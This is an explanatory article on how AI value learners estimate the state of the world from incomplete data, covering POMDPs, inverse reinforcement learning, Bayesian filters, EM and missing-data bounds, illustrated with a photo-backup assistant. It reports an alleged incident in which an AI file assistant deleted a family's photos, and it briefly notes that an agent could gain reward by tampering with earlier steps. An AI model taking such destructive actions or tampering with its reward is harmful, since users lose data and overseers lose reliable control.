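# Estimating the state of the world from partial data in AI value learning

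## Why does learning values require an estimate of the state of the world?

Value learning means inferring what people value from evidence, so that an AI system can act on those values. The evidence is mostly what people do and the judgements they give when asked. Researchers took up the problem because most real tasks have goals that are hard to specify by hand. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) attribute part of this difficulty to the user having only an implicit understanding of the task's objective. Learning from people is also difficult, because the survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes the data as "often noisy, partial, or biased".

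Values apply to states of the world, which an AI system has to estimate from sensor readings, files and messages, some of them incomplete and some false. Even a system that knows exactly what a family cares about can therefore do the family great harm by getting a fact wrong. Factual errors can also lead a system to misread what the family cares about. People act on the facts as they understand them, so a system that has those facts wrong will draw the wrong conclusions about their values from what they do. Below, "the learner" is the AI system that infers values, and "the person" is the one whose values it infers.

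### An assistant, some photos and a status light

Suppose an AI assistant looks after a family's laptop. The disk is nearly full, mostly with original photos, and a backup copy sits on a separate drive. The assistant may delete the originals if the copy is intact. It sees only a status light on the drive, and the light is imperfect: it shows green in 95 cases out of 100 when the copy is intact, but also in 20 cases out of 100 when the copy is damaged. (All figures about this family are illustrative.)

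A similar case reached the press in February 2026. Nick Davidov, a venture capitalist, asked Claude Cowork, an Anthropic assistant that works directly on a user's files, to organise his wife's desktop. By his account, reported in Landymore's *Blundering Husband Asks Claude AI to “Organize” Wife’s PC*, it deleted 15 years of family photos. The assistant wrote afterwards that its script had run a delete command "on what it thought was a separate empty folder". The evidence is thin, because *Incident 1441* in the AI Incident Database marks the case as alleged and lists a single press report, and a model's explanation of its own mistake is not a reliable record of the cause. Taken at face value, though, the explanation describes an error about what was in a folder, not an error about values.

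### States, observations and decisions

The state is everything about the world at a given time that affects what happens next or how good things are. For the assistant, it includes whether the copy is intact, whether the originals are still on the laptop and how full the disk is. An observation is the data that reach the learner or a person, here the colour of the light. It depends on the state but may not be enough to determine it. The two percentages above are a small observation model, which gives the probability of each observation in each state. An observation model and an account of how states change together make up a world model.

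A reward function assigns numbers to states, or to states and actions, according to how good they are. Suppose deleting the originals is worth +1 to the family when the copy is intact, because it frees disk space, and −100 when the copy is damaged, because the photos are lost. Leaving everything alone is worth 0. This function doesn't depend on the light. A function that instead gave +1 for "deleting while the light is green" would lead to different choices on exactly the days when the light is wrong.

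The standard model of decisions over time is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action in each state leads to each next state, and a reward function. The agent knows the state at every step and looks for a policy, a rule from states to actions, that collects the most reward over time. Chess comes close to meeting the requirement that the state is known, since the board shows nearly everything that matters to the rest of the game.

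In a card game with some cards face down, players can't see the full state. Such problems can be modeled as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, in which the agent receives observations but never the state itself. Karl Johan Åström described the general framework in 1965, and *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) applied techniques from operations research to it for AI readers. The agent can summarize its past actions and observations as a belief, which is a probability distribution over states. A procedure called a filter updates the belief after each action and observation. The photo assistant, for example, might assign a probability of 0.9 to the copy being intact. Some actions are worth taking only because they reduce the agent's uncertainty. Restoring ten pictures from the backup drive as a test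 frees no space, but it may be the best thing the assistant can do.

A learner that only has to act arguably does not need an explicit estimate of the state. A rule that maps the whole history of observations directly to actions can do as well as one that goes through a belief about the state, and a large neural network might work this way. The assistant should become less willing to delete as evidence grows that the copy is damaged, but it can store that evidence in any form. An explicit estimate is harder to avoid when the learner has to interpret what someone else did.

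### Getting a reward function from people

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts from rewards and searches for good behaviour. If a mother always opens the backup copy and looks through it before she clears an album from the laptop, the learner can infer that she values the photos well above the disk space. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) posed the problem for optimal behaviour in Markov decision processes. *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2021) defines IRL more broadly as inferring an agent's reward function from its policy or observed behaviour.

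Ng and Russell began by characterising the whole set of reward functions for which a given policy is optimal, because there is never just one. For example, a reward function that is zero everywhere makes any behaviour optimal. A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would determine it, and the reward function is generally not identifiable from behaviour alone. Their setting, a Markov decision process, also assumes that the person knows the state at every step, so her actions reflect only what she values and never what she failed to notice.

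People are not optimal either, and most later work replaces that assumption with softmax choice: people choose better options more often, with probability proportional to the exponential of the option's scaled value. In symbols,

P(option) ∝ exp(β × value of option),

where β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 she chooses at random. If one album is worth a point more to her than another, the rule predicts that she will choose it for printing 73% of the time at β = 1 and 95% of the time at β = 3.

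Behaviour is not the only evidence. In a preference comparison, a person judges which of two courses of events is better, e.g. a weekend on which the assistant cleared the duplicates from the laptop or one on which it touched nothing. The usual model of such judgements goes back to a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. Each alternative has a score θ, and

P(person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ_A − θ_B))).

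This is softmax choice with two options and β = 1, since dividing exp(θ_A) by exp(θ_A) + exp(θ_B) gives the same probability. The probability depends only on the difference between scores, so adding ten to every score changes no prediction, and comparisons cannot fix the zero point of the scale. Leike and colleagues proposed building systems on this general plan, first learning a reward function from interaction with the user and then training the system to maximise it. The formula has no term for what the person knows about A and B, so using it means assuming that she judges the alternatives themselves, when she may have seen only a summary of each.

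### Hoang's five steps

*A Roadmap for End-to-End Robust Alignment* (Lê Nguyên Hoang, 2018) treats estimating the state of the world as a separate step in alignment, the problem of making the goals of algorithms match human preferences. Hoang divides alignment into five steps and gives each a human name. Erin collects data, Dave infers the likely states of the world from that data, Charlie scores how desirable those states are, Bob turns the scores into rewards, and Alice chooses actions to maximise the rewards. Only Alice acts on the world. The steps need not be five separate programs, and Hoang thinks merging Charlie with Dave may often save computation. Hoang presents the paper as a speculative research programme, and no experiment supports this division over another. The division helps separate errors that look alike from outside. If a system deletes a user's photos, for example, Dave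 may have misjudged whether a usable copy existed, or Charlie may have undervalued the photos, and these errors need different remedies.

Dave receives raw data, which Hoang expects to be messy, redundant, incomplete and partly hacked. Some distortions are unintentional. For example, an image search for chief executives may return a larger share of men than there is in reality, which would mislead a system that treated the results as a fair sample of companies. Other distortions are deliberate, because many parties have a reason to feed false data to an influential algorithm. Dave has to allow for both, and Hoang compares this work to a journalist's checking of one source against another. A statistical model of global health has already been used for this kind of estimation, to reconstruct the likely causes of death in countries that lacked data.

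Dave passes on "a compact report of all likely states of the world", with their probabilities. Hoang grants that even this compact report might run to billions of pages and that no human might be able to read it. Dave usually cannot compute the probability of every possible state, so Hoang suggests approximation, for instance by sampling. Dave then draws a manageable number of states, likely ones more often than unlikely ones, and passes on the collection.

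Hoang argues against passing on only the most likely state because several conflicting interpretations often fit the same data, and Dave may pick a wrong one. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising probabilities given new data, does not justify full belief in any one of them. Passing on only the best guess also causes a practical problem in the photo example, where "the copy is intact" is the best guess whether its probability is 51% or 99.99%. An assistant that received only that guess would behave identically in both cases, which the family would not want.

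Charlie should score every state in Dave's report, which produces a spread of scores. If the assistant deletes the originals when the copy has a 0.9 probability of being intact, the outcome is worth +1 with probability 0.9 and −100 with probability 0.1. An earlier version of the paper, *A Roadmap for Robust End-to-End Alignment* (2018), already included the five steps and the claim that Bob would also need this spread to set rewards well. Hoang thinks it is probably a bad idea to reward Alice with the average score, because she could then gain by tampering with the steps before hers.

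Hoang stresses the difference between data and states, but the description of Alice uses the symbol s_t for the state of the world in one paragraph and for newly observed data two paragraphs later. This slip is common in reinforcement learning, where many test problems are games in which the data and the state are the same.

### Dewey's value learner

Seven years earlier, Daniel Dewey had compressed most of this into one line. Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, argued that an agent built to maximise rewards will often work at cross-purposes to people, since what it pursues is reward and what they want is something else. His alternative was an agent that starts without knowing its utility function (a function that assigns a number to a whole course of events, where a reward function usually scores one step at a time). Such an agent can learn any utility function, Dewey wrote, "so long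 as we provide them with an idea of what constitutes evidence" about it. In slightly simplified notation, the agent chooses the action a that maximises

Σ_h P(h | past, a) × Σ_U P(U | h) × U(h).

The outer sum runs over possible complete interaction histories h, each containing all the agent's actions and observations from the first step to the last. P(h | past, a) is the probability of h given what has happened so far and the agent's current action a. The inner sum runs over candidate utility functions. U(h) is the utility that candidate U assigns to h, and P(U | h) is the probability that U is the right candidate given h. Because h includes actions and observations still to come, the agent judges each future by what it would know about people's values at the end of that future.

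For example, an assistant might be considering whether to delete a family's original photos, with two candidates for what the family values: it treasures the photos, or it cares only about disk space. If the assistant deletes them, there is a 0.9 probability that nothing further happens, and that history scores +1 under both candidates. There is a 0.1 probability that somebody later tries to restore an album, fails and is distraught. That history scores −100 under the first candidate and +1 under the second, but it also makes the first candidate much more likely, with a probability of perhaps 0.99. Weighting the two scores by the candidates' probabilities gives about −99 for the bad future. The total for deletion is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−99), or roughly −9. Leaving the photos alone scores 0, so the assistant leaves them.

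The formula does not include the state of the world. Dewey's utilities take interaction histories as input, and the estimate of the state is only implicit in P(h | past, a), because the agent must in effect weigh whether the copy is damaged to predict whether a restore will fail. This is enough for predicting observations but may not be enough for valuing outcomes. Suppose the copy is damaged and nobody tries to restore anything before the history ends. The history is the same as if the copy were intact, so every U must give both cases the same number, although in one of them the photos no longer exist. A designer could define U(h) as the average worth of the states that are possible given h, weighted by their probabilities. But that puts a state estimate inside the utility function, and it presupposes an account of how a value can refer to something that no observation shows.

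### Whose ignorance?

Dewey left it to the designer to say what counts as evidence about utilities. When the evidence comes from human behaviour, the answer depends on what the learner and the person each know about the state, because either or both may not know it.

Suppose the mother deletes the originals herself while the light is green, and the assistant later learns from the drive's error log that the copy was damaged. Assume softmax choice with β = 1 and two hypotheses, that she treasures the photos (with the rewards given earlier) or that she is indifferent to them and gets +1 from any deletion. If she had known about the damage, she would have deleted the photos with a probability of about e^−100 if she treasured them and 73% if she was indifferent, so the assistant would conclude that she does not care about them. But suppose she relied on the light and was 99.5% sure that the copy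 was intact. If she treasured the photos, her expected reward for deleting them was 0.995 × 1 + 0.005 × (−100), or about +0.5, and she would have done so with a probability of 62%. That is so close to 73% that the deletion is hardly evidence either way. The assistant knew in both calculations that the copy was damaged, so its conclusions differed only because it assumed different things about what she believed.

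In the reverse case, the mother knows the copy is sound because she restored the whole archive to another computer this morning, while the assistant can see only the red light. She deletes the originals. An assistant that assumes she shares its belief will see her as reckless or indifferent. One that allows for her knowing more can infer that the copy is probably fine, since she would not have deleted the photos otherwise. Her behaviour is then evidence about both the state and her values, and the learner has to decide how much of it to attribute to each.

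Hoang briefly discusses the person's side of the problem when describing Charlie's step. He argues that people's present preferences are unlikely to be the ones they would have if they were more informed and thought more deeply, and that Charlie should estimate those better-informed preferences. He suggests that the preferences people state when asked may be closer to these than preferences inferred from behaviour, and says this distinction is neglected. His argument covers cognitive biases and moral change over generations as well as ignorance of the state. A mother who trusts a faulty light, however, lacks only one fact, and to correct for this a learner has to estimate what she believed at the time.

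Davidov's case had some of both. According to its own message, the assistant mistook a full folder for an empty one. Davidov then looked for the photos in the computer's trash and in iCloud, Apple's online storage, and found them in neither place. He said he nearly had a heart attack. But the photos were still recoverable. Apple's support staff told him about a feature that restores an earlier backup, and he got them back.

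## How are partial observations turned into probabilities over states?

A filter updates a belief in two steps. It first predicts how the state may have changed since the last update. It then corrects that prediction using the new observation, raising the probability of states that made the observation likely and lowering the rest.

Both steps follow from ordinary rules of probability. Write b(s) for the current probability of state s, T(s′ | s, a) for the probability that action a leads from s to s′, and O(o | s′) for the probability of observation o in state s′. For the world to be in s′ after the action, it must have been in some state s before and moved from there. Adding up these routes gives the predicted belief:

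b̄(s′) = Σ_s T(s′ | s, a) × b(s).

Bayes' rule then weighs each predicted state by how well it accounts for the observation:

b′(s′) = O(o | s′) × b̄(s′) / Σ_x O(o | x) × b̄(x).

The sum in the denominator is the overall probability of the observation, and it makes the new probabilities add up to one.

The derivation assumes that the next state depends on the past only through the present state and the action, and that the observation depends only on the state it comes from. If both assumptions hold, the belief contains everything that past data reveal about the present (Boyen and Koller, 2013, *Tractable Inference for Complex Stochastic Processes*), and the assistant can discard the old readings. But the assumptions fail easily. For example, if drives tend to break in the week after a power cut and the model's state doesn't record recent power cuts, the belief loses information that the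 history contained.

### The photo example in numbers

A cheaper backup drive than the one described earlier has a less reliable light, which shows green with probability 0.9 if the copy is intact and 0.3 if it is damaged. Before looking at the light, the assistant assigns a probability of 0.8 to the copy being intact. It then sees that the light is green. The probability that the copy is intact and the light is green is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, and the probability that the copy is damaged and the light is green is 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. The assistant's probability that the copy is intact therefore rises to 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.06), or about 0.92.

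Overnight, an intact copy has a 5% chance of becoming damaged, and a damaged copy stays damaged. Prediction therefore lowers the belief that the copy is intact from 0.923 to 0.923 × 0.95 = 0.877. The next day the light is red, which has a probability of 0.1 if the copy is intact and 0.7 if it is damaged. Multiplying each state's predicted probability by its probability of a red light gives 0.0877 for intact and 0.0862 for damaged. Dividing 0.0877 by the sum of the two lowers the belief that the copy is intact to about 0.50.

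An assistant that skipped the prediction step would have calculated 0.63. *Belief-State Engine* (Chattopadhayay and Halder, 2026) reports that an earlier version of its own algorithm accidentally left this step out, and that the result is wrong whenever the state can change between observations.

Prediction also limits how confident the assistant can become from the light alone. Each green reading triples the odds that the copy is intact, but the prediction for each night lowers them again. Starting from 0.8, the belief never rises above 0.974, however many green readings follow. With the rewards used earlier, +1 for a safe deletion and −100 for a disastrous one, deleting is worthwhile only if the belief is above 0.990. The assistant would need a better test than the light, such as restoring some files.

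### Why exact updating becomes intractable

For one copy that is either intact or damaged, the belief is a single probability. An archive of 300 albums, each intact or damaged, has 2^300 possible states, or roughly 2 × 10^90. An exact belief needs a probability for every state, which is more than any computer could store. If the albums were independent, 300 numbers would be enough.

State variables that start out independent rarely stay that way. In an example from Boyen and Koller, all the variables start out independent and few influence each other directly, but all of them are correlated after three time steps, or after two if observations also come in. Albums on one drive behave similarly because they share a motor and a power supply, so evidence about one album is also evidence about the others. Continuous quantities add a separate difficulty because the sums become integrals that usually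 have no closed form.

Boyen and Koller's remedy is to return the belief to a simple form after every update, for instance by sorting the variables into groups and treating the groups as independent. Each simplification adds some error, but they proved that the accumulated error stays bounded under certain assumptions. They measure error by relative entropy, the average of log(p/q) under the exact belief p, where q is the approximate belief.

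The proof relies on randomness in how the world changes. The overlap between two current states is the sum, over all possible next states, of the smaller of their two transition probabilities. The smallest overlap between any pair of current states is γ, a number between 0 and 1. One prediction step multiplies the relative entropy by at most 1 − γ, because random changes blur the difference between starting points, and correction does not increase it on average. If each simplification adds at most ε, the total error stays below ε/γ. For the backup drive, an intact copy and a damaged copy can be in the same state tomorrow only if both are damaged, and the smaller of their probabilities of being damaged is 0.05. So γ is 0.05 and the error stays below 20ε. For a state that never changes, γ is 0 and the theorem gives no bound. The theorem also covers only simplifications made under a correct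 world model, and a wrong model can cause larger errors.

A small error in the belief can still cause a large loss of reward. *Value-Directed Belief State Approximation for POMDPs* (2013) objects that bounds of this kind generally give little information about the quality of decisions, and that Boyen and Koller choose their groups to minimise relative entropy, not lost reward. Suppose there is a 0.05 probability of a virus that wipes both the originals and the copy, and nothing else threatens either. The probability of losing both is then 0.05. A belief that treats the two losses as independent puts it at 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, which is twenty times too low, even though the belief has the right probability for each loss separately.

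### Kalman filters

Rudolf Kalman published the best-known approximation in 1960. His filter is exact if the state changes linearly and all the noise is Gaussian, because a belief that starts as a bell curve then remains one, and a mean and a variance describe it completely. (With several variables, the variance becomes a table of variances and covariances.) For a single quantity with predicted mean m and variance P, and a sensor reading y with noise variance R, the correction step is

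K = P / (P + R), m′ = m + K × (y − m), P′ = (1 − K) × P.

Suppose the assistant predicts that the drive's temperature is 40 °C with variance 4, and a sensor with noise variance 12 reads 48 °C. Then the Kalman gain K is 0.25, so the estimate moves a quarter of the way to the reading, to 42 °C, and its variance shrinks to 3. With a less noisy sensor, K would be larger and the estimate would move further toward the reading.

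Weather forecasters use a variant of the Kalman filter, the ensemble Kalman filter, which estimates the mean and covariances from a collection of simulated states. Extensions of this family of filters work in Gaussian systems with more than a million variables.

A bell curve fails when the belief has more than one peak. If the backup drive is either at home or at the grandmother's house, the curve will be centred somewhere between them. *Neural Bayesian Filtering* (Solinas, Haluška and colleagues, 2025) tests a similar case, in which a sensor measures only the distance to a moving target, so the target could be anywhere on a ring around the sensor. A bell curve puts much of its probability inside the ring, where the target is not. The paper scores each filter by the negative logarithm of the density it assigned to the true position, where lower is better. The ensemble Kalman filter scored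 5.25, against about 0 for a method that could represent the ring.

### Particle filters

A particle filter represents the belief by a large collection of sample states, or particles, so the belief can take any shape. *From POMDP Theory to Deep RL with Particle Filters* (Tan and Xu, 2026) uses the standard loop, which samples each particle's next state from the transition model, weights the particle by the probability of the new observation in that state, and then draws a new set of particles in proportion to the weights.

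With 1,000 particles, the assistant's belief after the first green light has about 923 particles in which the copy is intact and 77 in which it is damaged. Overnight, about 46 of the intact ones become damaged, leaving 877 intact and 123 damaged. After the red light, each intact particle has weight 0.1 and each damaged one 0.7. The two groups now have nearly equal total weight, so the fresh draw contains about 500 of each.

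Weighting particles works well only when there are few variables. Each extra measured variable multiplies a particle's weight by another factor, so small differences between particles compound until one particle has nearly all the weight. *Curse-of-dimensionality revisited* (Bengtsson, Bickel and Li, 2008) proved that the largest weight tends to one as the number of variables grows, unless the number of particles grows extremely fast. In the Gaussian case, the number of particles must grow roughly exponentially with the number of variables. In the paper's simulations with 10, 50 and 100 variables, the largest weight still moved towards one even as the number of particles rose from 316 to 100,000. Drawing fresh particles resets the weights, but *Data Assimilation in the Geosciences* (2017), an overview of the methods behind weather forecasting, finds that this is quite often not enough.

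Redrawing causes its own loss because it copies heavy particles and drops light ones. *Belief Embedding Tree Search* (2026) points out that it never introduces a state that the set did not already contain. This matters most for unlikely disasters, which the family would want the assistant to keep in its belief. Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that the drive holds somebody else's backup. A set of 1,000 particles has about a 90% chance of leaving that possibility out. If the transition model can't produce it either, no later evidence will bring it back, however strong.

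Even with few variables, some errors remain however many particles are used. Tan and Xu split the gap between their system's reward and that of the best possible behaviour into separate terms for errors in the learned world model, the particle belief, the simulated futures and a shortcut used for planning. Only the particle term shrinks as the number of particles grows.

### Markov chain Monte Carlo and variational inference

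Hoang expected that Dave, the step in his scheme that infers the state of the world, would have to use one of two general methods for approximating Bayes' rule. One of them, Markov chain Monte Carlo, moves randomly among the possible states, visiting probable ones more often. For the 300 albums, the algorithm might start by guessing that all are intact, propose a small change such as marking one album as damaged, and compare the probabilities of the two versions given the data. If the new version is more probable, the algorithm always accepts it. Otherwise, it accepts the new version with a probability equal to the new version's probability divided by the old one's. The huge sum in the denominator of Bayes' rule cancels in that ratio, so the algorithm doesn't have to compute it.

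If the chain runs long enough, the states it collects are a fair sample from the exact belief, but this can take a very long time. Suppose a power surge either spared every album or ruined them all. A chain that changes one album at a time has to pass through hundreds of very improbable combinations to get from one possibility to the other, and it may never get there. Each new observation also changes the exact belief, so the chain has to run again. Arcieri, Papakonstantinou and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Belief Markov Models for POMDP Inference*, give these problems as a reason for looking for other methods.

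Variational inference turns the problem into a search. The designer picks a family of simple distributions, and the algorithm looks for the member q that comes closest to the exact belief. It can't measure that distance directly, because it doesn't have the exact belief, but it can use the identity

log P(o) = L(q) + KL(q ‖ exact belief),

where KL is relative entropy and L(q) is the average of log O(o | s) under q minus the relative entropy of q to the prior. The left-hand side doesn't depend on q, and relative entropy is never negative. So L(q) is a lower bound on log P(o), and raising it brings q closer to the exact belief.

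In the photo example, log P(green) is log 0.78, or −0.248. L(q) is −0.325 if q repeats the prior of 0.8, and it rises to −0.248 if q is 0.923. The bound is then exact and the search ends. With 300 albums, the designer might restrict q to distributions in which the albums are independent, and even the best of these may be a poor approximation.

The approximation q tends to be overconfident. KL in this direction heavily penalises q for putting probability on states the data nearly exclude, but only lightly penalises it for leaving out states the data allow. When two very different explanations fit the data, q often concentrates on one of them. Hoang suggests variational methods as a practical way to reason with many interpretations, but they can bring back the single best guess he wanted to avoid.

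### Networks that compute beliefs

Several recent projects train neural networks to do part or all of the filtering. Some change only what the network stores. For example, *Belief-State RWKV for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) replaces the opaque memory of a recurrent network, which processes a history one step at a time, with an explicit estimate and a measure of its uncertainty.

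Solinas and colleagues keep the two steps of the filter but use a network to store the belief. At each update, their system generates new particles from the stored belief, moves and weights them as usual, and compresses the result into a fixed list of numbers. Because the particles are new each time, repeated copying is less likely to eliminate possibilities. They compared the method with other filters at tracking targets in an arena with obstacles. The score measured the distance between the forecast distribution and the truth, so lower is better. With one target, an ordinary particle filter did best, scoring 1.09 against 1.28 for the new method. With five targets, the particle filter scored 1.69 and the new method 0.93. The ensemble Kalman filter did slightly better still, at 0.90, and needed far less computation. The network also did worse on targets that stayed close to the walls, because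 its training had rarely included beliefs of that shape.

This method needs a known world model and, for training, a record of the true states. Both are available in a simulator, but seldom in real life. Arcieri and colleagues' deep belief Markov model needs neither. It has separate networks for prediction, correction and the observation model, all trained by raising the variational bound on recorded actions and observations.

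The first test of the method used a simulated bridge with five hidden conditions, four maintenance actions and three possible inspection results, a problem small enough to compute the exact beliefs for comparison. Each round of training used 500 runs of 100 steps. After a few rounds, the learned beliefs predicted the true condition almost as well as the exact ones did. However, the exact beliefs identified the second-worst condition only 7% of the time, and the learned beliefs never identified it. This is mostly because the inspections carry too little information to single out that condition, a problem no filter could fix.

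Their last test used a simulator fitted to ten years of measurements and repairs on the Swiss railway network. Here the learned beliefs were clearly worse than the exact ones. For one of the four track conditions, they were right 48% of the time, compared with 88% for the exact beliefs. Arcieri and colleagues still regard the learned beliefs as informative, which is fair, but the gap is large enough to matter for maintenance planning.

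### Fitting a world model without seeing any states

If someone had opened a hundred backups and noted the colour of the light each time, the assistant could get the figures for the photo example by counting. Usually nobody has done this, and the assistant has only the colours. The problem then looks circular, because the assistant needs the observation model to infer the states and the states to estimate the observation model.

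Expectation–maximisation, which Arthur Dempster, Nan Laird and Donald Rubin named in 1977, avoids the problem by alternating between the two. Suppose the assistant has records from 100 drives of the same make. Someone checked each drive's light ten times in one week, and we assume that no drive's condition changed during that week. The light was green in nine of the ten checks on 80 drives, and in three of the ten on the other 20.

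The assistant begins with a guess, say that half the copies are intact and that the light is green with probability 0.6 on intact copies and 0.5 on damaged ones. In the expectation step, it applies Bayes' rule to every drive under this guess. A drive with nine green readings has a probability of 0.805 of being intact, and one with three has 0.266. In the maximisation step, it treats these probabilities as fractions of drives. The 80 mostly green drives contribute 64.4 intact copies and the other 20 contribute 5.3, for a total of 69.7. Weighting each drive's readings by its fraction gives a green share of 0.85 for intact copies. The same calculation for damaged copies gives 0.61. The assistant replaces its guess with these new figures and repeats both steps.

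| | Share of copies intact | Green if intact | Green if damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial guess | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| After round 1 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.61 |
| After round 2 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| After round 3 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.30 |

Three rounds recover the figures used above without anyone opening a backup. No round can make the recorded data less probable under the model, but the process can stop at a solution that is not the best. If the assistant had started with the same green probability for intact and damaged copies, it could not have told the drives apart, and the two estimates would have stayed equal in every later round.

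When states change over time, the expectation step also has to use later observations. A week of red lights after Tuesday is good evidence about the state on Tuesday. The maximisation step can then estimate the daily risk of damage as the expected number of nights on which a copy went from intact to damaged, divided by the expected number of nights that began with an intact copy. An assistant choosing what to do today has no later observations yet, so it uses them only when fitting the model to past data.

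Other methods skip the alternation. *Differentiable Filtering for Learning Hidden Markov Models* (2025) runs the filter inside a network, uses it to predict each next observation, and adjusts the transition and observation probabilities to improve the predictions.

None of these methods can determine which real condition each learned state represents. If the initial guess in the example had given the higher green probability to damaged copies, the algorithm would have reached the same solution with the labels swapped, with 80% of copies "damaged" and a light that is mostly green when they are. It would have predicted the lights equally well. Arcieri and colleagues met the same problem with the bridge, where the network could give the label of the best condition to another one. This may not matter for a maintenance simulator, but it matters a great deal for a learner that attaches values to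 states, because a reward of −100 for deleting the originals when the copy is damaged would then apply when the copy is fine. To find out which label means "damaged", someone has to open a few backups and check them.

Predictive state representations describe the present situation by the probabilities of future observations given possible actions, rather than by hidden states. Examples are the probability that the light will be green at the next look, or that an album will open if the assistant tries to restore it. After each new observation, the system updates these predictions by conditional probability. A test t is a sequence of actions with the observations that should follow. After the system takes action a and observes o, the new probability of t is the earlier probability of o followed by t, divided by the earlier probability of o, both given a.

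If the copy cannot change before the next look, the probability of a green light is 0.3 + 0.6b, where b is the belief that the copy is intact. A prediction of 0.78 is therefore equivalent to a belief of 0.8, and no information is lost in this small example. The assistant could check every quantity in the representation, so there are no labels to swap. As with Dewey's formula, though, values can then attach only to observations, such as whether an album opens, and not to the photos themselves.

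### Data that are missing for a reason

Suppose that one morning the light is dark. A filter that treats this as no data skips the correction step and leaves the belief that the copy is intact at 0.8. That is right if the light goes dark equally often on intact and damaged copies. But if it is dark on 1% of mornings when the copy is intact and 20% when it is damaged, a dark light is evidence of damage. The two products are 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.008 and 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so the belief that the copy is intact falls to 0.008 / (0.008 + 0.04), or about 0.17.

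Statisticians classify such cases using a scheme Donald Rubin introduced in 1976. Data are missing completely at random if the chance of a gap doesn't depend on any of the data. They are missing at random if it depends only on recorded data. Otherwise they are missing not at random, and the chance of a gap depends on the missing value itself, as with the dark light. The term "missing at random" is misleading, because the gaps can follow a very regular pattern.

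In a hypothetical survey of 1,000 households, 600 report whether they have clean water, and 420 of those do. If the other 400 forms were lost in the post purely by chance, the best estimate of the share of all households with clean water is 420/600, or 70%.

Now suppose half the households are in a town and half in the countryside. In the town, 450 report and 360 of them have clean water, which is 80%. In the countryside, 150 report and 60 of them have it, which is 40%. If the silent households in each area resemble those that answered, the estimate for all 1,000 is the average of 80% and 40%, or 60%. The raw figure of 70% was too high because the town answered more often. Weighting the two areas by their true size removes this selection bias. Hoang treats selection biases more generally as cases of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in combined data disappears or reverses within each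 group. The two problems overlap, but Simpson's paradox can arise in complete data, and grouping does not remove selection bias when whether a household responds depends on the answer it would have given.

If households without clean water answered only half as often as the others because they spend the day fetching water, the true share would be 54%, ignoring the split between town and countryside. The 600 forms fit all three explanations equally well. Telling them apart requires outside knowledge or a visit to some of the households that didn't answer.

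The economist Charles Manski proposed starting from what the data establish without any such story. At one extreme, none of the 400 silent households has clean water, and the share is 420/1,000. At the other, all of them have it, and the share is 820/1,000. The truth therefore lies between 42% and 82%, if the answers received are correct. In general, if a fraction r of people answer and a fraction p of those say yes, the bounds are

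r × p ≤ true share ≤ r × p + (1 − r).

The width of the interval is 1 − r, the fraction of households that did not answer. Surveying a million households with the same response rate would still leave the interval 40 points wide, because more data of the same kind only make the estimates of its two ends more precise. Assumptions can narrow the interval, and stating them shows what one must accept to get the narrower range. For example, assuming that the households that did not answer are no better supplied than the others lowers the upper end to 70%. A learner could use the whole interval instead of a single probability, but it would then need a rule for acting on intervals. The bounds are also valid only if the answers are honest, so they do not protect against falsified forms.

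### Causes of death without death certificates

The global health model that Hoang mentions comes from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation at the University of Washington, which estimates how many people die of each cause in every country, including countries where few deaths get a medical certificate. The hidden state is what people died of. The observations include death registers where they exist and, elsewhere, interviews in which relatives describe the symptoms before a death. A fatal fever might be malaria or pneumonia, so these interviews are noisy evidence of the cause. The models also use data from neighbouring countries and earlier years, along with related facts such as income and access to health care.

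These estimates are far more useful than leaving the countries blank, and health ministries cannot wait for perfect registers, but the estimates depend on assumptions about the missing data. Where registers are missing because a country is poor or at war, poverty and war also change what people die of. Adjusting for income works if places with and without registers have similar causes of death at the same level of income, which is the "missing at random" assumption. The interviews may have a similar problem. Researchers learn which symptoms go with which disease largely from deaths whose cause doctors had established, often in hospitals, and people who die at home may have had different illnesses or described them differently. Few certificates are available to check the estimates in the places where they matter most.

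## How well do present AI systems track what they cannot see?

A large language model has no separate filter. It learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large amount of text, and nobody specifies what it should keep track of. But what people write often depends on facts they don't mention. Someone reading a family's messages will predict them better after working out that the backup drive has failed, even if no message mentions it. Training on prediction alone may therefore produce something like a belief, and researchers have looked for one inside trained networks.

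### Reading a belief from activations

Most language models are transformers. For every token, each layer of a transformer produces a long list of numbers, called activations. A linear probe is a formula that tries to calculate a belief from them. If a is the list of activations and b is the correct belief, the probe is

b ≈ W × a + c,

where W is a table of weights and c a list of constants. The researcher chooses both to minimise the squared error on some examples and then tests the formula on others. The usual score, R², is 1 minus the probe's squared error divided by the squared error of always answering with the average belief. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that does no better than the average scores 0.

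Fitting a probe requires the correct belief for every example. Most experiments therefore use data from a hidden Markov model, which is like a POMDP without actions. Its hidden state changes at random and produces tokens with known probabilities, so a filter can compute the exact belief. In the example of the cheaper backup drive, a probe would have to recover the beliefs of 0.92 and 0.50 from a network that had received only the colours of the light.

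In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on data from processes with hidden states. One process had three hidden states, so each belief is a point in a triangle, and the exact beliefs form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. A probe on the network's 64 activations recovered the same fractal. When the researchers shuffled the beliefs among the sequences, the probe put every point at the centre of the triangle, so the fitting procedure alone could not have produced the pattern.

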